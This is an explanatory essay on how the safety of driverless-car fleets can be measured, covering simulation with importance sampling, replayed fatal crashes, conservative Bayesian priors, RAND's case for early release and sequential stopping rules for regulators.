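The estimated crash rate is proportional to the assumed frequency of red-light running. If drivers actually run the light once in 20,000 crossings, the true crash rate is 10 in 10 million, five times the estimate and far outside the interval. More simulation would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Errors can also multiply, because the weight in a longer simulation is the product of P/q for every choice the surrounding traffic makes. A traffic model that overstates each of ten probabilities by 10% overstates the weight by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

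*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how much of the range of possible scenarios is dangerous, which does not require knowing how often each scenario really occurs. This may help to compare two systems, but it does not produce a crash rate, because a common danger counts no more than a rare one.

Importance sampling also works badly for dangers that nobody suspects. Suppose the software in the example also crashes once in every million ordinary crossings. The true rate is then six times the estimate. But the simulation includes only 5,000 ordinary crossings, so it has a 99.5% chance of missing this kind of crash. A single such crash would have a weight of 2 and would raise the estimate about a thousandfold. The estimates from many repeated simulations would therefore average out to the true rate, even though nearly every one would be much too low.

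Many automated-vehicle crashes may occur in ordinary driving conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

Real traffic has too many possible scenarios to list. Feng and colleagues addressed this in an influential 2023 paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by training simulated vehicles through trial and error to make dangerous moves around the car under test. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) used the same technique.

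A 2026 study by Liu, Feng and colleagues turns this approach into a test that outsiders could run on any company's software. At each moment, the simulator multiplies the probability of each move a nearby vehicle might make by the chance that the move would cause a crash. It then makes the most threatening vehicle's dangerous moves more frequent, while the other vehicles drive normally. Because the testers can't see inside the software, the simulator estimates the chance of a crash from a model of a human driver. It may therefore generate too few situations that are easy for people but hard for the software.

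The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track in Michigan. Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. The test also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed it.

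Autoware crashed so often that the test hardly needed importance sampling. At one crash every 332 miles, 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce about 100 crashes. A system as safe as human drivers would need 33 million miles to produce as many, and the study doesn't show how well importance sampling works for a system like that.

To check the simulator, Liu and colleagues ran simulated human drivers in it, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. But the method in Part I adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until their crashes resemble the real statistics, so the agreement mainly shows that the adjustment worked. Correctly predicting the crash rate of a city whose records weren't used in the adjustment would be stronger evidence. The test also gave Autoware the true position of every object, so it excluded perception errors like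 those that preceded Uber's fatal crash.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

A simulator can also replay real crashes with the software in place of a human driver. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) did this for fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran driverless taxis.

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The researchers obtained records for 92 and simulated 72. They replaced only drivers of light vehicles that were not towing anything, on roads Waymo had mapped with speed limits of 45 mph or less. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that the work was for Waymo.

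The software replaced one driver at a time, in 91 roles. In 52 it was the *initiator*, who made the unexpected move that led to the crash, and in 39 it was the *responder*, who had to react. The researchers tested the version that Waymo intended for its taxis in February 2021, and gave its simulated sensors a realistic range and delay. Since the software obeys the speed limit, it could have avoided some crashes just by arriving later than a speeding human. The researchers therefore usually chose its starting point so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other road user took no evasive action, which made the test harder. The researchers ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

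| Role of the software | Cases | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the initiator role, the software avoided every crash without emergency braking or swerving, for example by stopping at red lights and staying in its lane. In the three responder crashes that were unchanged, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four that became less severe, another vehicle turned left across the car's path, and the software reduced the car's speed at impact by 19% to 66%. With only 39 responder cases, the 95% interval for the share of crashes avoided runs from about 66% to 92%.

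These percentages don't show how the software compares with human drivers overall, because the study simulated only situations in which humans crashed. Suppose human responders face 1,000 dangerous left turns and crash in 10. Software that avoids 82% of those 10 crashes would still crash in about 2. But if it also crashes in 1% of the 990 turns that the humans handled safely, it would have about 12 crashes in total, more than the humans.

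It also leaves out crashes that only a machine would cause. Over the same driving,

rate ratio = 1 − share of human crashes prevented + (new crashes / human crashes)

If software prevents 90% of human crashes but causes new ones at half the human crash rate, the ratio of its crash rate to the human rate is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Deaths would fall by 40% if the crashes were equally deadly, but a study like this one, which tests the software only on past human crashes, would report a 90% reduction. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover crashes the software might initiate, and that people may behave differently around driverless cars. Simulating old human crashes could not have revealed that a Cruise car would drag a pedestrian while pulling over.

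The reconstructions add uncertainty. They rely mostly on police records, which often leave out other traffic that could have blocked the software's view. The software also only narrowly avoided some of the crashes at junctions, so a small error in speed or position could have changed the result.

Waymo's later road record fits the pattern in these simulations. Its cars have a much larger advantage over human drivers at intersections than in front-to-rear collisions. This is some evidence that the simulations captured real strengths and weaknesses, but it does not confirm the predicted percentages for fatal crashes.

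### What human supervisors prevented

Companies usually test self-driving software with a trained operator ready to take over, who prevents some of the crashes that would show how safe the software is. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many crashes the operators prevented. The data cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix with operators in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles.

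Whenever an operator took over, Waymo used *counterfactual simulation* to model the next few seconds as if the software had stayed in control. Replaying everyone else's recorded movements in such a simulation can create unrealistic collisions. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to brake, so in a replay that driver would run into the slowing Waymo. When paths overlapped like this, Waymo replaced the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve.

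The cars had 20 real contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations added 27. Two of the real contacts would also have been worse if the operator had not taken over. Operators therefore prevented 27 of the 47 contacts (57%) and made two others less severe, for a combined 62%.

| Severity | All contacts | Contacts that operators prevented or softened |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 30 | 16 (53%) |
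| Some chance of injury | 17 | 13 (76%) |

The difference between the rows could be due to chance, but trained operators plausibly intervene most often when a serious crash seems likely. If so, a supervised record understates the system's rate of serious crashes more than its rate of minor ones.

If supervisors prevent a share s of crashes, the software alone would have 1/(1 − s) times as many as the record shows. At Waymo's 57%, that is 2.3 times as many, and at 95% it is 20 times. A good record could therefore come from safe software or excellent supervisors. Another company cannot use Waymo's 57%, because its software and supervisors are different.

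The estimate of s depends on the simulation being right in a very large number of cases. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so there must have been over 27,000 takeovers, most presumably routine. If the simulation had wrongly shown no contact in one of every 1,000, it would have missed at least another 27 contacts, doubling the number prevented. Schwall and colleagues note that their model gave one fixed response to each situation, whereas a real driver might have been distracted. The simulation could also overcount contacts. In one simulated crash, a wrong-way driver hit a Waymo that had already stopped, because the researchers assumed that the driver was too impaired or tired to swerve.

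None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause severe injury, but Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes.

### Checking a simulator against reality

A simulator can miss real failures if it is too easy, or produce failures that wouldn't happen in reality if its hazards are unrealistic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses, while 107 reported measures of sensor data or perception. Making simulated images more realistic may not change how the car drives, but a tiny timing error can turn a near miss into a crash.

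The behavior of other drivers is also hard to simulate. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), simulations often leave out the emergency reactions drivers make before real crashes, which makes the simulated collisions unrealistically aggressive. Running more tests in the same simulator does not correct such errors, because every test shares them.

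Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose accepting a simulator only if its failure rate is close enough to the real one. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but these data give only 83%, so they reject the simulator. After improvements, the simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, and they accept it. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios, which give a precise rate of 2.8%, and widen the confidence interval by 2 points on each side to allow for simulator error. This gives a final interval of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate.

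But the 500 real scenarios alone give an interval of 1.8% to 5.0%. The 50,000 simulated scenarios do not improve the upper limit, which matters most for safety, because the allowance for the simulator's error outweighs the extra precision.

A tolerance of 2 percentage points would be useless for deaths because it is far larger than the death rate. Checking a simulated death rate to within 20% would take about 100 real deaths, as many as measuring the rate directly. Developers can more easily check parts of a simulation, such as how often people run red lights or how far away the sensors can detect objects, and they can treat the simulation's results as prior evidence to combine with data from real driving.

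Simulation is better suited to finding faults than to measuring rare failures, but it doesn't always find faults better than ordinary driving does. Zhao and colleagues show that the better method depends on which scenarios the fault affects. Suppose a fault causes a failure in 1% of cases of one type of scenario. If testers divide 10,000 tests equally among 100 types, including that one, they have a 63% chance of finding the fault. If they instead draw 10,000 situations at random from real driving, their chance is 10% if that type makes up 0.1% of driving and 99% if it makes up 5%.

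Finding more faults also doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs, which found that over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of those faults could reduce the failure rate less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

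## Combining earlier evidence with a short operating record

Before a system has driven far, its developer usually has some reason to think it is safe, such as simulation results, test-track trials or checks of the design. *Bayesian inference* combines this earlier evidence with the operating record. It starts with a *prior*, the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before seeing the record. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed record at a given rate r, which for a record without failures is e^(−rn). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the *posterior*, the updated probability of each rate.

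Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a fleet has a tenth of the human death rate. The fleet then drives far enough for human drivers to have one death on average, and has none. What happens to the remaining 10% of doubt depends on how dangerous the assessor thought the fleet might be. If the alternative was 1.5 times the human rate, the doubt falls to

0.1 × e^(−1.5) / (0.9 × e^(−0.1) + 0.1 × e^(−1.5)) ≈ 2.7%

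| Death rate if the fleet is not safe | Doubt beforehand | Doubt after no deaths | Doubt after one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human rate | 10% | 0.0006% | 0.06% |
| 1.5 times the human rate | 10% | 2.7% | 29% |

A short record with no deaths can almost rule out a disastrous fleet, but it can't do the same for a fleet that is slightly worse than human drivers. Even one death would barely change the result in the first row, because a fleet that bad would have had about ten.

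Priors meant to be neutral can also lead to different results. A uniform prior treats every rate as equally probable, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to low rates. To be 95% sure that a fleet without a death has a lower death rate than RAND's human baseline, an assessor needs 275 million miles with the uniform prior, 56% more than the 176 million needed with the Jeffreys prior. In the 2020 study of road testing by Zhao and colleagues, the gap between these priors shrinks to 21% after one death and about 1% after 43. The choice of prior therefore matters most for a new fleet, which has few deaths or none.

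### Looking for the worst prior

Few assessors could justify a probability for every possible death rate. Strigini, Bishop, Povyakalo, Zhao and colleagues therefore developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor then finds which of the priors that fit those beliefs gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

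Let X be the unknown probability of a death per mile. The assessor has confidence θ that X is no higher than an engineering target ε, and is certain that it is no lower than some floor p_L. After k deaths in n miles, the conservative confidence that X is at most p is the lowest value (strictly, the infimum) of

∫₀ᵖ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x)

over every prior F with P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p_L) = 1.

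If there are no deaths and ε is below p, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the target and the rest just above p, where a clean record does least to disprove it. The confidence is then approximately

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Zhao and colleagues set p to RAND's human death rate and the target rate to one hundredth of that. The table gives the death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers. The first and fourth rows are their published results, and the others follow from the formula.

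| Prior belief that the fleet meets the target | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The 69 million miles only raise the assessor's confidence from the 90% prior to 95%, though they are about a quarter of the 275 million miles that the classical test requires. Classical confidence of 95% means that a fleet deadlier than humans would pass the test less than 5% of the time, whereas the Bayesian figure means that someone who accepts the prior should give the safety claim at least a 95% probability.

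A single death raises the requirement under the same method from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million for the classical test. After a death, the worst prior puts the 90% belief at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per 10¹⁵ miles, or about 300 years of all American driving. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so it counts heavily against the belief. That floor is far too low for a count that includes every fatal crash a car is involved in, since another driver can hit a stationary car. Raising the floor to the target reduces the requirement to about 500 million miles.

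The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. For example, a prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound on the death rate does not necessarily give the highest average death rate. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the worst prior for one claim to assess another can make the assessment unjustifiably optimistic.

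### From one safe period to the next

Showing that a fleet will get through its next few months safely is easier than showing that it beats human drivers. Regulators can certify aircraft one short period at a time, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Flight tests might provide only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million. But regulators initially need confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet. If those go well, the experience supports six more months with a larger fleet.

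Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate this in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. The assessor states a probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it has faults, its failure rate could be anything, and the calculation again assumes the worst case. The table shows how much further operation a safe record supports with 95% confidence.

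| Prior belief that there are no dangerous faults | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Further time if the fleet grows steadily, as a multiple of past time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |

With a 92% prior belief, two safe months support ten more for a fleet of constant size, which brings total operation to six times its earlier level. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its earlier level after only √6, or about 2.45, times the original period. One safe year therefore supports about another year and a half.

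Bishop and colleagues think this works best for simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. Nobody can plausibly claim that a car relying on machine learning has no dangerous faults, so for such cars they use a claim of a very low accident rate instead. Over a short period, this makes little difference. In their example, an assessor is 80% sure that accidents occur at most once in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence in each next step. One test car could run for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. Those 13 vehicle-months would support another 39 vehicle-months, or just over four months with nine cars.

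At an assumed 10,000 kilometres per car each month, the 52 vehicle-months total about 320,000 miles. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about a 95% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash. Completing each period safely can limit the harm from a trial, but it is almost no evidence that the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. The method also stops working after one accident, because an accident disproves the belief that there were no dangerous faults.

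### Moving to a new city or version

The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. They suggest that the assessor state a probability that the new situation is no worse than the old one. An added safety monitor or a repaired fault might support a high probability, but not certainty, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The assessor can estimate how often that happens from the history of similar changes.

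Suppose a fleet has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance required with a 90% prior belief, and its operator wants to make the same claim in a second city. According to Zhao and colleagues, the fleet needs no more miles if the assessor is certain that the second city is no worse. It needs 19 million more death-free miles there if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

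The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed in the first city. In the worst case, the 20% doubt about the move adds to the original 10% doubt about the target, so the assessor starts with 70% confidence. Driving in the first city can reduce the original doubt but not the doubt about the move. By their formula, even after a billion death-free miles there, the assessor would still need 167 million in the second city. The same calculation applies to a software update, so pooling a new version's miles with those of its predecessors implicitly assumes that the update adds no doubt of its own.

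*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its invented example, dangerous situations make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. The 90% is still a judgement. Fewer dangerous situations are a reason to expect fewer failures, but the car could handle some summer conditions, such as glare or crowds of cyclists, unusually badly.

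### What could justify the prior

The 69-million-mile result depends mostly on the prior, and a 90% belief that a fleet is a hundred times safer than human drivers is very hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking what share of earlier systems, verified by engineers in a similar way, turned out to be as safe as intended. To be 95% confident that this share is at least 90%, an assessor would need 29 such systems, all of them as safe as intended. There are not 29 earlier driverless fleets with long records, and showing by driving alone that even one fleet met the target would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

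A car's design may provide better evidence. Some cars have a separate safety monitor that doesn't use machine learning, for example one that brakes when a fixed obstacle gets too close. Engineers can verify a simple monitor more thoroughly than the main software. But Bishop and colleagues (2022) point out that dangers in traffic can be hard to detect, and that how well a monitor works depends on the mistakes of the car it monitors. Expensive verification can also miss serious faults. They cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

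A falling rate of takeovers by human supervisors is weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues note that supervisors sometimes intervene unnecessarily or miss real dangers, and that an improving trend does not show that the latest update was an improvement.

The assessor must not count the same evidence towards both the prior and the operating data. If the first 20 million clean road miles helped persuade the assessor that the fleet met its target, they cannot also count towards the 69 million.

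### Where a safety case fits

A safety case can supply the prior, and operating experience then strengthens or weakens its argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference as one way to do this, but requires that the tests use the same software version that the claim is about.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, describe how doubts about such an argument arose during the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software that was to shut the reactor down in an emergency was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided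 a backup. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it. Testing is practical at that level because 4,602 representative demands without a failure give 99% confidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a similar choice for general-purpose AI. A developer could claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or only that the chance of misuse causing more than a stated amount of harm is below some percentage. The second claim is weaker, but the argument for it may deserve more confidence.

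Even a small doubt about a safety case can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner types have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100. For a passenger who doesn't know which type is which, the risk per flight could be as high as

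0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or 10,000 times the certified figure. Improving the main claim to one accident in a billion flights would barely change this. A backup argument would help much more. If separate evidence established that even the bad types have at most one accident in 10,000 flights, the bound would fall to about 10⁻⁵.

Safe operation can also reduce this risk quickly at first. In an example from the 2011 paper, an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. Before any operation, the worst-case chance that the system fails on its next demand is 1 in 95, because there could be a 1% chance that it always fails. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance falls to about 1 in 1,750.

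### When the developer supplies the prior

The developer usually knows most about the system and has the most to gain from a favourable prior. In the driving example, raising the stated belief from 80% to 90% cuts the required driving by 75 million miles, and raising it to 95% eliminates it. Outsiders would find it hard to show that 95% was wrong. Salako and colleagues (2021) warn that choosing whichever form of prior gives the best result would be "an unethical and dangerous practice". An independent assessor could set the prior before seeing the operating record, but would still depend on the developer for much of the evidence.

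Sceptics therefore have good reason to prefer operating data alone. Crashes and miles are easier to check than internal tests, and the classical calculation gives the same answer whoever does it. Someone must still judge which events to count and which miles are comparable, and the records may lack important details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor whose log shows that it failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They find that trying to use such data cautiously can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

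A short operating record alone usually supports no conclusion about deaths. People who must still make a decision will then rely on prior beliefs, often without stating them. A fairer report would give the classical result first and then show how strong a prior the safety claim needs. With the human rate and target from the driving example, an assessor who has seen 50 million miles without a death would need to have been about 92% sure beforehand that the fleet met its target to be 95% sure now that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Developers and sceptics can then argue about whether the earlier evidence justifies that 92%.

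## Deploying while the evidence is still incomplete

Most of the evidence on whether a driverless fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers comes from driving it does after entering service. Waymo's commercial fleet drives as far in 16 months as RAND's hundred test cars would in 12 years. Regulators therefore lack the evidence they would like when they decide whether to allow driverless cars, and either decision can lead to deaths.

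Suppose a new kind of car would take over 1% of American driving, or about 33 billion miles a year. Human drivers are involved in roughly 390 deaths over that distance. Releasing the car would add about 200 deaths a year if it is 50% deadlier than human drivers, while delaying it for a year would fail to prevent about 200 deaths if it is 50% less deadly. Crash reports would eventually show that a released car was deadlier, but nobody could identify the people who died because a safer one was delayed.

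### RAND's case for early release

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND made the best-known argument against waiting. They modelled 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
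| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | – |
| Cars account for 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves about 520,000 more lives, even though the first cars are barely better than human drivers. Waiting does not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 futures, though the totals are similar in some.

These results depend on inputs the user chooses, so they are not forecasts. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the inputs include how safe the cars are at first, how quickly they improve and spread, and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model then calculates how many people would die.

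The most important assumption is that cars improve much faster once many people use them. Waymo's record casts some doubt on this. With fewer than 4,000 cars, the company has reached an injury-crash rate 82% below that of human drivers on the streets where it operates. It needed hundreds of millions of miles on public roads to get there, but it didn't need to sell cars to millions of people. A small commercial fleet is a third option besides mass release and waiting, and it may provide much of the learning with far less risk.

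A more serious objection is that the early-release scenario assumes the first cars are 10% safer than human drivers. Showing this through driving would take about 60 billion miles. If the cars in the earlier example are 10% safer, releasing them saves about 40 lives in the first year, but if they are 50% deadlier, it causes about 200 additional deaths. A regulator choosing between these two possibilities would need to be at least 83% sure that the cars are safer before expecting release to save lives that year. The long-run gains might justify release at a lower probability, but only if the cars improve as they do in the model.

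Kalra acknowledges the problem, telling RAND that researchers still need a way to know when cars have reached a given level of safety. She also thinks the right time for release is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. That worry was reasonable. As Teoh and colleagues point out, one crash was enough to end Uber's programme and another to end Cruise's. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and states that this did not influence the research.)

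### Why repeated checks produce false findings

Early release is easier to defend if someone monitors the fleet's record and stops the fleet if it looks dangerous. But an ordinary significance test allows for only one analysis, at a time chosen in advance. Each further check makes it more likely that a striking result will appear by chance. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the probability of at least one false finding when two treatments are equally good and researchers repeatedly test the data at the 5% level as it accumulates.

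| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Quarterly checks would therefore give a 13% chance of a false finding within a year and a 25% chance within five years, and the chance approaches 100% as the checks continue indefinitely.

The same thing happens with deaths, though more slowly. If a company extends RAND's test after each death, for up to four deaths, a fleet that is only as safe as human drivers has a 12% chance of passing instead of 5%.

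One solution is to divide the 5% chance of a false finding among the checks beforehand. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares the 5% to $5 in a bank account. Researchers might spend $1 on each of three early checks and $2 on the last. Each check then has a stricter threshold than 5%, and the total chance of a false finding stays within 5%.

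Another solution is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed for situations where data arrive continuously. The tester compares how well two possible failure rates explain the record so far. Suppose that human drivers would have had μ events on average and the fleet has had k. The record is then

ρ^k × e^(−(ρ − 1)μ)

times as probable if the fleet's rate is ρ times the human rate as it is if the two rates are equal. If the fleet is no worse than human drivers, the chance that this ratio *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. Wald's full test also has a lower limit, at which the tester clears the system and stops. A regulator would probably ignore that limit and keep watching.

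Vaccine regulators have long experience with such tests. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an American programme that adopted them to check for side effects every week. A common version today uses whichever value of ρ best fits the data. Its threshold depends on the planned number of checks and, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, has to be set before monitoring begins. Korean researchers used this version for monthly checks on COVID-19 vaccines, according to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

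### A stopping rule for 500 cars

Suppose that a company runs 500 driverless cars, which together drive 500,000 miles a week, and a regulator wants to stop them if they are twice as dangerous as human drivers. With ρ = 2, the ratio reaches 20 when

k ≥ 4.3 + 1.44μ

so the rule can never act before the fifth event. How many events happen before it acts depends on how dangerous the cars really are.

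| Fleet's true rate, compared with human drivers | Average number of events before the rule acts |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 or 6 |
| 3 times | 9 |
| 2 times | 17 |
| 1.5 times | About 120 |

The second table shows how long the rule takes to trigger if the fleet is twice as dangerous. It uses Waymo's human benchmarks for the first three outcomes and the national rate for fatal crashes.

| Event counted | Average time before the rule acts |
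|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 4 to 5 weeks |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 10 weeks |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 18 months |
| Fatal crash | 19 years |

A rule based on injury crashes works well if the cars have every type of crash at twice the human rate. By the time the rule was triggered, the fleet would have had about one serious crash on average and a 7% chance of a fatal one. But if the cars had an ordinary injury record and ten times the human rate of fatal crashes, only a rule based on fatal crashes would detect the problem, after about 15 months and five or six fatal crashes.

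A rule designed to catch that extreme case, with ρ = 10, could trigger after two fatal crashes if both happened in the first 10.6 million miles. The regulator could use both rules by splitting the 5% budget equally between them, though each would then trigger a little later. Investigators may not need to wait for either rule, since a single crash can reveal a fault serious enough to justify stopping the cars.

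A larger fleet would have the same average number of events before the rule was triggered, but they would happen sooner. Starting small helps mainly because people take time to report crashes and respond to them. If a fleet that did 1% of American driving had fatal crashes at twice the human rate, it would have about 93 of them during a month's delay. At that rate, the 500 cars would have an average of 0.07. A small fleet also limits the damage from a fault that affects every car at once. Such faults make the rule less reliable too, because it assumes crashes are independent.

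In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, Templeton proposes moving self-driving cars from test tracks to supervised driving and then to closely monitored public use. If accidents become too frequent, the company limits where the cars operate and brings back safety drivers until it has fixed the problem. It can do this without switching off every car. Templeton argues that a service would lose its customers if it stranded them all one morning.

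Software companies often release an update to a small share of users first, and regulators could ask carmakers to do the same. If 10% of the fleet has the new version and it is as safe as the old one, about 10% of crashes should involve it, provided that both groups drive the same distance per car in similar conditions. This comparison needs no human baseline. Lindon and Malek developed tests for such comparisons in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020). The tests remain valid however often a company checks the data, even if the underlying crash rate changes over time.

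### No alarm is not proof of safety

The stopping rule limits false alarms to 5% but does not limit the chance that a dangerous fleet keeps driving. A fleet 40% deadlier than human drivers might never trigger the rule. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems on similar grounds. That proposal compared an acceptable failure rate with a worse one, so it did not guarantee that unacceptable systems would usually fail validation.

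To support a claim that a fleet is safer, the test has to compare the human rate with a lower one. If the lower rate is half the human rate, a fleet with k deaths passes once

μ ≥ 6.0 + 1.39k

Because this test can be checked at any time and continued after a death, it needs 550 million miles without a death at RAND's baseline, instead of 275 million. A fleet that really has half the human death rate would need little extra distance. On average, it would pass after the distance in which human drivers would have had 19.5 deaths, compared with 19.4 for the fixed test with 80% power.

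The difference matters more for Waymo's record on fatal crashes. If the company had adopted this sequential rule at the start, it would need about 400 million miles to pass with two fatal crashes, compared with 286 million for a single planned test.

### What quarterly updates change

Waymo's injury results are far too strong to be a product of repeated checks. But quarterly figures can mislead in other ways. Scanlon and colleagues describe several *reporting windows*, the periods of driving that an analysis covers. A company can report all its driving so far, the driving done with one software version, successive blocks of a fixed number of miles, or a rolling window of recent miles. Scanlon and colleagues recommend choosing the windows before the analysis and publishing results for more than one.

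An all-time figure is the most precise, but it responds slowly to change. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo adds about 52 million miles a quarter to its 271 million. If its injury-crash rate doubled in the next quarter, it would have about 70 injury crashes instead of 35. That would be an obvious warning, yet its all-time reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. An unchanged all-time figure is also weak confirmation of the previous one, since 84% of the miles behind it are the same.

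A rolling window or a fixed block of miles would show the change much better. The miles driven by a single version are the most relevant for deciding whether to keep that version on the road, but there may never be enough of them to give a useful result.

Old data can also change between updates. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example from vaccine monitoring. Four patients have a reaction, all in the four weeks after vaccination, when the vaccine is a plausible cause. If the vaccine is harmless, each reaction has a one-in-three chance of falling in that period, so the probability that all four do is 1.2%, low enough to raise an alarm. But if researchers later find that one reaction happened outside the period, the probability that at least three of the four fall inside it is 11%, and the alarm was unjustified. Silva and Maro recommend setting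 thresholds that allow for a stated number of such corrections.

A claim that cars are safe is at risk from missing events rather than from events counted by mistake. A cautious quarterly update would show whether the result still holds if every crash Waymo marks "unknown" turns out to be serious.

### What regulators require

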